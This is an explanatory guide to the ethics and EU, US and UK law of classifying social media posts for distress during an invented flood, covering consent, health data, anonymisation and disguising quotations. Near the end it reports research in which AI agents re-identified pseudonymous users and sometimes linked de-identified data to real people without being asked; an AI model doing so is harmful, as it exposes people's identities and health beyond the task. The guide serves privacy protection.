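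The four members who had done such research themselves rejected both extremes. They weighed the risk of each project and were willing to go without consent when a study counted thousands of posts and identified nobody. Hibbin and colleagues recommend this approach as best practice. It is sensible, but it reflects the views of only four people, who have an interest in rules that let them continue their work.

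*Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media* sets out three conditions under which a review board in the United States can waive consent for research on identifiable data: the research poses minimal risk, the researchers cannot obtain consent by reasonable means, and they protect participants' privacy adequately. The health office's project would easily meet the second condition. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because a table of distress labels poses more risk than a count. Many projects are never checked against these conditions because boards rarely examine research on public data, as Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya point out. A control room or a company that is not doing research may have no committee to consult.

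In practice, researchers seldom ask for consent. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 108 health care studies and found that 14 had obtained consent. Another 35 stated that a board had waived it or that they didn't need it, and 59 did not mention it. Six of the 14 got permission from the administrators of an online group, which is not the same as consent from the people who posted. All the studies were qualitative, a kind of research in which people read posts closely and often quote them. Golder's participants most wanted researchers to ask before quoting posts word for word, but only eight of the 52 studies that printed posts this way had consent.

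### Why asking everyone can fail in a flood

Suppose the health office sends a consent request to all 12,000 accounts on the first day and 5% agree. That figure is invented, but it isn't pessimistic. It would leave 600 accounts, an average of 24 per district. The sample would also be biased, because people with electricity, a charged phone and time to read are the most likely to reply, so the districts in most trouble could look calm. *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection* (Derksen, Ramasawmy and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about medical research, where selective sharing might bias the data and increase inequalities.

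Asking for consent can also do harm. Golder's participants called the logistics an "utter nightmare" and thought that direct messages would be intrusive and mostly go unanswered. During a flood, the message would arrive among warnings and calls from relatives, and it might look like one of the scams that follow disasters. If the office wrote only to flagged accounts, recipients would also learn that software had judged them to be distressed. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, gives a similar reason for not seeking consent: it would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures.

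That study also withholds the codes that a language model assigned to the posts, because publishing the codes would make individual teenagers easier to profile. The planned release does include the post IDs, so that other researchers can rebuild the collection. Anyone who rebuilds it could run a similar model and produce similar codes, so withholding them makes profiling take more work but does not prevent it.

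### What can replace individual consent

The easiest substitute is to point to the platform's terms and conditions. Golder's participants overwhelmingly rejected this, because nobody reads the terms and no clause could cover every kind of research. A public notice is better. Before the flood season, the health office could announce on its own accounts and on local radio what it will collect, what the classifier looks for, who will see the results and when it will delete the data. Participants in Mikal's focus groups and the German survey wanted this openness. A notice could discourage some people from posting, so it should explain separately what happens to calls for help. The baker may still miss the notice, and it can't count as agreement from anyone who hasn't seen it.

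An opt-out lets people who do see the notice refuse, for example by sending the office a one-word message. To keep respecting that choice, the office needs a list of the people who objected so that it can recognise their accounts. It should store the list apart from the posts and use it for nothing else. Opt-outs can also become a formality. One of Hibbin's interviewees said that a small-print version merely "solves the conscience of the researcher".

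If the office wants to print someone's words, it can wait until the water has gone down and then ask for their consent. Zhang and colleagues report that the Association of Internet Researchers recommends that researchers on large projects seek consent before publication from the particular people they want to quote. Writing to ten people a month later is practical, and they can refuse without losing any help. For the posts needed to train a classifier, Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, suggest inviting users to donate their data, perhaps through a platform feature that appears when they publish a post. Donations can't supply the daily totals, for the same reason that a 5% response can't.

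Before it builds anything, the office could also consult people who lived through an earlier flood. One of Hibbin's interviewees urged researchers to work out the ethics with the people whose data they use. Survivors could say whether a daily count would have bothered them, which words they would have hated to see quoted, and whether they would have trusted the health office with their usernames. They can't consent on the baker's behalf, but they could supply the evidence that the surveys lack, provided the office is prepared to drop the project if they object.

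Finally, people can change their minds after posting. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya went back to a sample of tweets they had collected about the 2020 US election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, and another 4% belonged to accounts that their owners had made private or deactivated. Most of the rest came from suspended accounts, so their removal doesn't show what the users wanted. Election tweets may disappear more often than flood posts, but the researchers suggest treating deletion as an implied opt-out. If the health office keeps posts to check the classifier's mistakes, it should regularly check whether the originals are still up, and erase its copies and labels for any that are gone. Otherwise it can delete the text and labels as soon as it has the day's total, so the baker wouldn't have to ask for a post to be erased.

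## Checking what the law and the platform allow

Suppose the invented flood happens in an EU country, and the health office plans to count flagged accounts each day and then delete the text and labels. It still needs a lawful ground for reading the posts. The main law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to both public bodies and companies. The office must work out whether the posts are personal data, whether a distress label is health data, and which provisions allow it to process the posts and labels. It must also follow the platform's terms, which can forbid something the law permits.

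### Whether a public post is personal data

The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, and it has no general exemption for what people publish themselves. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande writes in *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training* (2026) that public access to personal data does not by itself allow AI developers to collect and reuse it for training.

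The baker's post from day four is therefore personal data. The username points to the baker, and a search for the sentence may still lead to the baker after the office replaces the username with a code. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets identification broadly. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying people means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. An office that marks account 4117 for a follow-up message has identified the baker in this sense, even without learning the baker's name.

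The same row of data can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025. If the office removes the text and sends a university only codes and flags, the list may be anonymous for the university, as long as it has no realistic way of finding the people, while remaining personal data for the office. That stops being true if the university is likely to pass the list to someone who might be able to identify them. When a contractor runs the classifier on the office's instructions, the EDPB would decide whether the data is personal based on the office's ability to identify people, not the contractor's, so the office can't avoid its duties by outsourcing the work.

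### Whether a distress label is health data

Health data are personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The GDPR treats them as special category data, along with data on beliefs, sexuality and similar matters, and protects them more strictly than other personal data. A post saying "I've had panic attacks since Tuesday" clearly qualifies. The baker wrote only about the water, so any health information comes from the classifier.

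The CJEU has repeatedly extended the stricter protection to inferences. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian case, it held that the protection applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. The rules therefore apply to a classifier's inferences even if the classifier is often wrong.

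None of these cases involved an emotion classifier, and one could reasonably argue that fear of a rising river is an ordinary reaction that reveals nothing about health. The argument gets weaker as the label becomes more clinical. "Afraid" might fall outside the definition of health data, "in despair" is close to a description of someone's mental state, and a suicide-risk label is plainly health data. The health office would also struggle to maintain that the flags have nothing to do with mental health, because it uses them to decide where people need psychological care.

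The safest course for the office would be to treat every distress label as health data. Sorting the posts first would not help much, since some of the 12,000 accounts will mention insulin, a pregnancy or a panic attack. The EDPB notes, citing the *Meta* ruling, that when an organisation can't process the sensitive and ordinary parts of a data set separately, the stricter rules cover all of it.

### Which legal basis fits which user

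Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The GDPR relaxes some of its other rules for research, but research is not itself a legal basis, so a researcher still has to choose one of the six.

A public body usually relies on *public task*, which covers work in the public interest that EU or national law assigns to it. The health office would need a statute that makes it responsible for work such as psychosocial care after disasters. A public university can often rely on its legal mission to do research.

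*Vital interests* covers processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. The GDPR's preamble mentions humanitarian emergencies, including natural disasters, so this basis suits a control room that reads "trapped upstairs, water at the second step" and sends a boat. It is a poor fit for classifying 12,000 accounts in case one of their owners is in danger. It also stops applying after the rescue, so the control room needs another basis for keeping its records.

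Companies mostly rely on *legitimate interests*, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) sets out three conditions: the company or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Caught in the web*, reads the draft as effectively ruling out consent as a basis for scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A company that sells lenders a list of despairing account holders would have almost no case for legitimate interests. Safeguards strengthen a company's case, and the EDPB's anonymisation draft counts it in a company's favour if it anonymises the data at once and deletes the originals.

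The GDPR lets people object to processing whose legal basis is public task or legitimate interests, so the opt-out list described earlier serves a legal purpose as well as an ethical one. The GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before large-scale processing of health data, and the office could base this assessment on its list of possible harms.

### Which exception allows the use of health data

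Using special category data requires both a legal basis and an exception to Article 9's prohibition. Some exceptions are narrower than the legal bases they resemble.

| User and purpose | Likely legal basis | Likely exception for health data | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health office, daily totals by district | Public task | Public health or statistics | No statute provides for this use |
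| Control room, finding trapped people | Public task or vital interests | Vital interests, or data that the author made public | It labels everyone in order to find a few |
| University, study after the flood | Public task or legitimate interests | Research | National law doesn't permit it, or safeguards are missing |
| Company selling distress alerts | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent | Almost nobody has consented |

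The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone who is unconscious or cut off from contact meets that condition, but someone still answering messages may not. A control room would rarely need this exception if the person who posted included their own medical details in a plea for help, because another exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. That second exception doesn't cover what people post about their relatives. If the baker posts that a diabetic father is trapped and out of insulin, the father hasn't made that information public himself, so the control room has to rely on his vital interests or on a national emergency law.

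The exceptions for public health, substantial public interest, research and statistics all depend on EU or national law that provides safeguards. The statistics exception may suit the health office best. The GDPR's preamble describes a statistical purpose as one that produces aggregate results and doesn't support decisions about particular people. Producing 250 district totals fits that description, but looking up account 4117 to see how the baker is doing does not. If no law allows the office to process health data for such statistics, the project may be unlawful however well it protects the results.

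### What authors have "manifestly made public"

Analysts of social media often rely on Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR, which allows the use of special category data that the person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU read this narrowly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Where a service offers privacy settings, users must have knowingly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. A post from a deliberately public account probably meets this test, but a post by somebody who never found the settings may not.

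The CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) shows that making one fact about oneself public does not permit others to process all other data on the same subject. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that his statement did not authorise Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising.

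If the baker had written openly about panic attacks, that post still would not entitle a company, under *Schrems*, to buy the baker's browsing history and search it for more signs of anxiety. The ruling is less decisive about a classifier that reads only the public posts, because the Court was dealing with data from other sources and with advertising. A builder could argue that a label merely restates what the author published. That argument is fairly good when the label repeats a plain statement, but poor for the baker's actual sentence about the water, which doesn't mention despair. The safer reading is that the exception covers the words of the post and that the label needs a separate exception.

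In the same judgment, the CJEU held that data minimisation, the duty to use no more data than the purpose requires, prevents a platform from using personal data for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. The duty also applies to public bodies, so an office that wants totals for a ten-day period would find it hard to justify copying each account's posts from the previous five years.

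### When totals count as anonymous

The GDPR stops applying once data are anonymous. In July 2026, the EDPB published a draft on when data count as anonymous, to update an opinion from 2014. The draft offers three criteria for anonymity. Under the draft, the likelihood of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

| Criterion | The data meet it when | How the flood data could fail |
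|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to a single person | Only one row combines a small district, flags on days three to six and 14 posts |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | The posting times in a row match those on the platform |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | The map shows nine flags in a district where nine accounts posted |

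Data that meet all three are anonymous. If the data fail one, the office has to investigate further, for example by checking whether an isolated record really allows someone to single out its author. The data set must also be safe for everyone in it. If the method protects 24 districts but exposes one person in the smallest, the office has to treat the whole set as personal data unless it handles the exposed part separately.

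No Inference is the hardest to apply, because people can draw conclusions about someone from almost any statistic. The EDPB counts an inference as specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depend on the data in question and go beyond general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour might guess that Connor likes green, but that doesn't make the statement Connor's personal data.

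Where nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB suggests producing the output twice, once with the person's records and once without them. If the health office's map leads a neighbour to the same conclusion about the baker either way, the conclusion comes from the district as a whole. If it appears only when the baker's records are included, the map is revealing something about the baker. (Differential privacy turns a similar comparison into a mathematical guarantee.)

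The office can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores differences in what people know and can do, and asks whether anyone could re-identify a person by any method. This is cautious and may lead the office to treat anonymous data as personal. The *contextual approach* considers each relevant party in turn, such as a dishonest employee, a journalist, a police force or a criminal who breaks in. It follows the legal standard more closely, but the office can reach the wrong conclusion if it overlooks someone. The office might start with the simplified approach, then use the contextual one only for the attacks it has found.

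For a public map, the relevant parties include neighbours, who know things that a distant analyst does not. For a table on a locked server, they may not include neighbours, though the office would have to consider leaks. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to re-identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban. It expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so an assessment made for this flood may not hold for the next one.

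The EDPB says that builders need a legal basis even if everything they publish is anonymous, because turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing. That processing needs a basis under Article 6 and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. If anonymising is part of the same activity as the earlier steps and serves the same purpose, the basis and exception for those steps normally cover it too. But if an office had no right to label 12,000 accounts, publishing only totals doesn't make the labelling lawful.

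### The drafts on research and scraping

The EDPB issued two other drafts in 2026 that seem to fit this kind of project but cover less of it than their titles suggest. One, published in April, gives guidelines on scientific research. Researchers may presume that their work qualifies as scientific research if it meets six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability and transparency, independence, suitable objectives, and the potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways (EDPB, 2026). A university team studying the flood afterwards should meet all six. The health office's daily counts probably would not, because their purpose is to place counselling teams.

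If a study counts as scientific research, the law presumes that reusing data for it is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, though the original legal basis must still suit the new use. Researchers may also be able to refuse a request for erasure if erasure would seriously impair the study. But the rules that matter most for a study of distress are national research law and the specific rules on health data, which the draft EDPB guidelines leave out, as Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) points out.

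The scraping draft, from July, covers only private organisations that collect data to train generative AI. That excludes the health office and a company whose software only sorts posts into categories, but it would cover a company that fine-tunes a large language model on scraped flood posts. Organisations outside its scope can still use its advice on data minimisation, such as setting precise collection criteria, filtering out unneeded categories of data and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping.

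In its draft, the EDPB cites a ruling about search engines and accepts that a developer may collect some sensitive data by accident, provided it takes measures to prevent this. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), concludes that incidental collection is not automatically unlawful. Developers of a distress classifier can't rely on this, because the classifier's purpose is to find people in distress.

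The draft also explains that organisations must inform people about the use of their data, but may not have to notify them individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, especially in research or statistics. The GDPR then requires other protective measures, including making the information public, so the notice that the health office puts out before the flood season would help it comply.

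All three drafts may still change. The consultation on the research draft closed in June. White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* gives 30 October as the deadline for the other two.

### Whether the definition of personal data will change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. A company that received coded rows from the health office could then have argued more easily that the GDPR did not apply to it.

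In October 2026 the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, rejected the Commission's version. They agreed to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed the Commission's version.

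The Council can't change the law alone, and Parliament has not settled its position. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest political group, the EPP, was divided. The federation is lobbying for simpler rules, so it is not neutral, but whether negotiations paused is a simple matter of fact. For now, a builder should work with the existing definition.

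### Whether the AI Act's emotion rules reach text

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The words of a post are not biometric data, so the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices exclude systems that infer emotion from written text. These rules don't cover a classifier that reads only the baker's sentence, but they could cover one that also analyses the baker's voice in an attached video.

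A different part of the Act is more likely to affect the control room. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to dispatch emergency services or to set priorities for dispatching them. Software that ranks pleas by urgency and determines where the boats go first would appear to qualify, even if it never labels an emotion. Its provider would then have duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a builder needs to check when they take effect. A district map for placing counsellors looks much less like dispatching, though that argument would be weaker if an office used the map to rank emergency call-outs.

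### The United States and the United Kingdom

Whether a post is public matters more under American law. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available, which is one reason ethics boards rarely examine such studies. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, mainly binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would not usually apply to a company that labels strangers' posts.

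Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects "consumer health data", including health information that an algorithm infers from data unrelated to health. This seems to include distress labels, but the Act excludes publicly available information, and it is arguable whether that exclusion covers an unpublished label that software derived from a public post. The Act also exempts government agencies, so it poses more legal risk to a company selling distress alerts to insurers than to the health office. In California, the attorney general concluded in 2022 that a consumer's right to see personal information extends to inferences that a business has drawn, even from public sources. If other authorities adopt that reasoning, the fact that a post was public will give the analyst much less legal protection.

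The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, including the stricter rules for health data and the exception for what people have manifestly made public. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened parts of the law, creating a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that includes responding to an emergency. An organisation relying on one of these no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. A charity or company helping flood victims could rely on the emergency provision, but a public authority performing its official tasks could not, and anyone handling health data would still need a separate exception.

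The 2025 Act also confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research. However, except in approved medical research, the research provisions in British law do not apply when the data is used to make decisions about a particular person. A company could rely on these provisions to study how grief spread through the flooded districts, but it could not use the same analysis to decide whether to insure the baker.

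### Platform terms and researchers' access

A platform's terms are a contract, and a builder who breaks them can lose access in the middle of an emergency. X's developer policy has long forbidden developers to infer a user's health or to store such an inference. It has also allowed aggregate analysis as long as the developer stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs. The health office's table of flagged accounts would breach that policy. Its district totals could comply if the office keeps nothing about individual accounts, though the opt-out list would need X's agreement because it contains usernames. X also prohibits scraping without its written consent, so the office can't avoid the policy by copying posts from the website.

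Meta's terms for developers forbid using its data for surveillance or for deciding whether someone gets a job, insurance or credit. Approved researchers can search public Facebook and Instagram posts in the Meta Content Library, where they do most of their analysis in a controlled environment and can't freely download the posts. This protects the people who wrote the posts from stray copies, but it is little use to a control room that needs an address within minutes. Platforms often revise their terms, so the system's builders should check them before each flood season and keep a dated copy.

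EU law gives some researchers a right to access platform data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Since October 2025, a separate procedure has let national regulators approve researchers for access to non-public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

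These rights cover only research into systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health, public security or fundamental rights that arise from how a platform works or how people use it. A team studying how a false evacuation order spread during the flood would have a strong case. A team that only wanted to measure grief would have a weaker one, because the grief came from the flood rather than the platform. The health office and the control room can't use Article 40 to run a service, so they would have to buy access or negotiate an emergency arrangement with the platform, preferably before a flood.

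## Removing names and other identifying details

Under X's terms and the GDPR, the health office should keep as little as possible about each account. But its software has to read the posts to count people, so until the day's totals are ready, the office holds a table that an employee could misuse or a thief could copy. De-identification means removing details in that table that could identify a person, or making them less precise. This lowers the risk, but it seldom makes data from public posts legally anonymous, because the originals are usually still online.

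### One post, step by step

At 2:14 a.m. on day five, the baker posts again and links to a photograph: "Fourth night above the bakery, 12 Mill Lane. The sourdough starter gran left me has drowned. Dad keeps asking where Mum is. Jo, ring me on 555 0142."

| Step | What the office holds afterwards | What a neighbour could still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Collect only the needed fields | Username, time, place and text, but no profile, photograph or older posts | Everything in the post |
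| Work out the district, then replace the username with a code | Account 4117, district 9, 2:14 a.m. on day five, full text | Everything in the post |
| Strip names, numbers and links | "Fourth night above the bakery, [address]. The sourdough starter gran left me has drowned. Dad keeps asking where Mum is. [Name], ring me on [number]." | The bakery, if the district has only one |
| Coarsen place and time | District 9, day five; "the bakery" becomes "a business" and "fourth night" becomes "another night" | The starter, and a father who asks for his wife |
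| Paraphrase, if the office wants to quote the post | "One person, stuck upstairs for days, mourned something a grandparent had left them." | Perhaps the baker, if people know about the starter |
| Delete the text on schedule | Account 4117, district 9, day five, flagged | That the baker was probably flagged, if few accounts in the district posted that day |

The first step, collecting only necessary data, takes the least effort, because nobody can leak a field that the office never collected. *Ethical and legal considerations in social media research for health technology assessment* also recommends this. Later, the software has to work out the district before it removes an address such as "12 Mill Lane", or it can no longer count the post in the right place.

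The code should be random. If the software calculated it from the username with a public formula, anyone could run the same formula on a list of local usernames and look for a match. The office should store the list that connects codes to usernames on a separate machine and let only one or two people open it. Giving each account a new code every day would also be safer. The office can calculate the 250 district totals without linking the baker's posts on day four to those on day five, and that link would help someone trying to identify account 4117.

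Stripping identifying details from posts works well for phone numbers and web links, which have a recognisable form. It works less well for names, and it doesn't remove "gran", "Dad" or "Mum" because they aren't names. Coarsening, or making details less specific, can obscure some of the identifying information that remains. The exact time of a post needs to be removed even though it looks harmless, because anyone could find the original by comparing that time with those shown on the platform.

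A deletion schedule needs specific dates. The office might delete unflagged posts each night and flagged posts as soon as it has the total. It might keep a small sample for 30 days to check the classifier's mistakes, then delete the sample along with the list of codes. The schedule has to cover backups, or copies of the posts will remain after the originals are deleted.

The last row of the table contains none of the baker's words, but in one respect it is more sensitive than the post. A neighbour who read the post already knows about the starter and the father, so only the flag would be new to them.

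### Why a search can undo the coding

Removing the name from a quoted social media post may not hide who wrote it. The original is on a public website, so a search for the exact wording can lead to the account, with its username, photographs and older posts. When a hospital replaces a patient's name with a code, a stranger can't look up the original record in this way.

Researchers have quoted posts word for word for years. In *Don't quote me*, Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) examined 112 papers on population health that used Twitter data. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and in 68 of the 81 (84%), searching for the quotations led to at least one person who had been quoted. Twenty-three papers printed a username, which identified the account without a search. Zhang and colleagues found 52 studies that quoted posts only word for word. In 17 of these, the researchers said they had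 removed names and other identifying details, but that doesn't stop anyone from searching for the quotation.

Ayers and colleagues also question why the papers quoted tweets. All the papers drew conclusions about populations, so a quoted tweet added nothing to the evidence. The health office's map doesn't need quotations either. A few might make a report on the flood more vivid, but counsellors can find the right district without them.

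A distress label or a location makes a quotation riskier. Jones, Zahrah and Nurse (2024), in *Embedding Privacy in Computational Social Science and Artificial Intelligence Research*, warn that a quotation printed beside a predicted location could easily identify its author, even after the text has been cleaned. A flood report would tend to print this combination, for example by quoting a sentence from a post under the heading "district 9".

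### Which paraphrases hold up

Rewording a quotation is meant to stop people from finding the original post through a search. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested this on 22 research reports about Reddit, a discussion site where most people post under invented names. Three reports quoted posts word for word and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Using Google, Reddit's own search and an outside archive, Reagle found the original post behind at least one quotation in all three verbatim reports and in 11 of the 19 reworded ones.

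Many of the failures came from carelessness. One research team had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase. Another had changed little besides punctuation, and Reagle found six of its 13 sources. In a third report, none of the three search services could find the sources from the reworded text, but the researcher had printed the discussion titles unchanged, and these led to all five sources. Some researchers had intended to paraphrase but lost track. One explained that the team swapped quotations in and out during revisions and probably assumed that somebody else had reworded them.

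The disguises that worked usually came from researchers who had rewritten whole sentences, or who had drawn on a dozen or more forums, which left far more text to search. One researcher had searched for each reworded phrase before publishing, and Reagle traced none of the eight. But testing helps only if it is as thorough as the search someone else might run. Another researcher had kept rewording until Google returned nothing, yet Reagle traced 12 of 17 phrases by limiting the search to Reddit's website and the year named in the report.

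Reagle identified accounts but did not try to learn anyone's real name. Reagle also knew of no case in which a research quotation had harmed a user. The study was small and Reagle searched alone by hand, so a determined attacker might have found more. Reddit also made its own search less literal in April 2022, after Reagle had collected the data.

Posts quoted in a report on the invented flood would be easy to find, because everyone knows the region, the ten days and probably the hashtag, which narrows the search to posts from 12,000 accounts. Reagle and Gaur (2022), in *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources*, advise replacing the unusual words first and changing the structure of the sentence. Changing "gran" to "grandmother" in the baker's post would do little to disguise it if "sourdough starter" and "drowned" remained. They also suggest a shared spreadsheet that lists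 each original beside its disguise, which would have prevented some of the mix-ups that Reagle heard about. Anyone with the spreadsheet could trace every author, so the office would have to guard it as carefully as the list of codes.

Some recent studies do test whether their disguised quotations can be traced. Miani, Leiße and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of giving birth during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed German comments on a public Facebook page. They referred to commenters by number, removed places and exact dates, and translated the quotations into English. They then searched for each quotation on Google, both in English and translated back into German, and with Facebook's search tool, and found none of the originals. They also waited more than six months before sharing any results. These are good precautions, but all the comments were on a single post, so much of the protection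 depends on nobody finding that post.

Winter and Lavis (2021) went further in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Young People's Mental Health in the UK*. Their material was closer to flood posts because it included young people writing about fear, bereavement and suicidal thoughts. Instead of quoting posts directly, they used phrases so common that they could be anyone's, such as "I miss my friends", or blended several similar posts. They published no hashtags and only a few example search terms. They developed these rules with a group of young people who had experienced mental ill-health or distress.

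In *Navigating Detransition Borders*, Sanders, du Plessis and colleagues (2023) studied posts by people who had reversed or were reconsidering a gender transition, some of whom described feeling suicidal. They did not name the website and removed usernames, ages and occupations, but kept some direct quotations alongside paraphrases. Their list of safeguards doesn't include searching for those quotations online to check whether they led back to the posts.

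Readers may object to paraphrased quotations. One researcher told Reagle that an audience of sociologists was upset to learn they had been looking at fabricated quotes. The objection is reasonable, because a reader can't check a blended quotation against anything. The health office can partly address it by saying that the wording is its own. A counsellor can learn nearly as much from "Several people mourned things that relatives had left them" as from the baker's sentence, and a neighbour can't trace the paraphrase to one household.

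### What language models can work out from the rest

A phrase search needs the original wording, but a language model can also work from the facts that remain in a text, such as a trade or a habit. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such models inferred people's location, occupation and income from what they wrote online. One system extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. From the baker's post, a model could infer a trade and a parent who may have dementia. The guess about dementia might be wrong, but it would still be damaging information to hold about someone's father.

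Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could work out people's names. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave AI agents with web access a summary of what remained. The agents correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly gave no answer in the rest. When they gave a name, they were right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

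The researchers warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile isn't trying to hide, and has probably written freely about work. The agents named a smaller share of users, between 25% and 52%, in two smaller sets from Reddit. The 67% figure therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many people in a flood an agent could name.

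A short-lived account that posts three times about rising water would probably be much harder to identify. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those with ten or more films in common. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that models can name the username behind some Reddit comments without any other context, and that longer texts are easier to attribute.

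However, three things make it easier for an attacker to identify people in the flood. First, most people in danger post from the account they already have, so anyone who finds the baker's original post can also read years of the baker's other posts. Second, the average district in the invented flood has only 480 accounts, so there are few candidates. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, their method found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Third, a neighbour already knows things that no web search would find. The experiments didn't include neighbours, so they can't show how much this knowledge helps.

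Identification can also happen by accident. Ko, Jeong and colleagues found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) that AI agents sometimes linked data stripped of identifying details to real people without being asked to. A health office employee who asked an agent to summarise the week's posts might get the baker's name along with the summary. The office can reduce that risk by denying web access to any model that reads the posts.

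### How well automatic anonymisers work

Nobody can remove identifying details from 12,000 accounts' posts by hand every night, so the office would need software. Older tools look for names, places, dates and numbers and mask them. Newer ones use a language model to rewrite the text.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 tools on invented texts, such as medical conversations, based on real American population statistics. After each tool had processed the texts, a language model tried to recover the personal details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if the other details gave it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

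When the texts gave details in their standard form, the model still re-identified 44% of people on average after anonymisation, compared with 100% before. When the texts used slang or odd formats, the average after anonymisation was 69%. When details were only implied, the tools reduced the rate only from 32% to 28%. Flood posts contain plenty of slang, misspelling and half-written addresses, so the 69% figure is probably more relevant to them. But the test texts were at least 750 words long, and a short post gives away fewer details.

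How well a tool hides people's identities can also depend on the language. Presidio, a free masking tool from Microsoft, left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1, a language model, left 24% to 26% identifiable in all three languages. A team analysing posts in other languages shouldn't rely on a tool's English results.

Counting masked words can make a text seem safer than it is. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, tested anonymisers on court judgments and on invented online texts that averaged 260 characters, about the length of a flood post. Even when a tool masked over 90% of the identifying passages, it sometimes protected only 33% of the personal information, because a model could infer the rest from context. Tools that concentrated on one main person also left the other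 people in the text more exposed. In the baker's post, those people would be the father and Jo.

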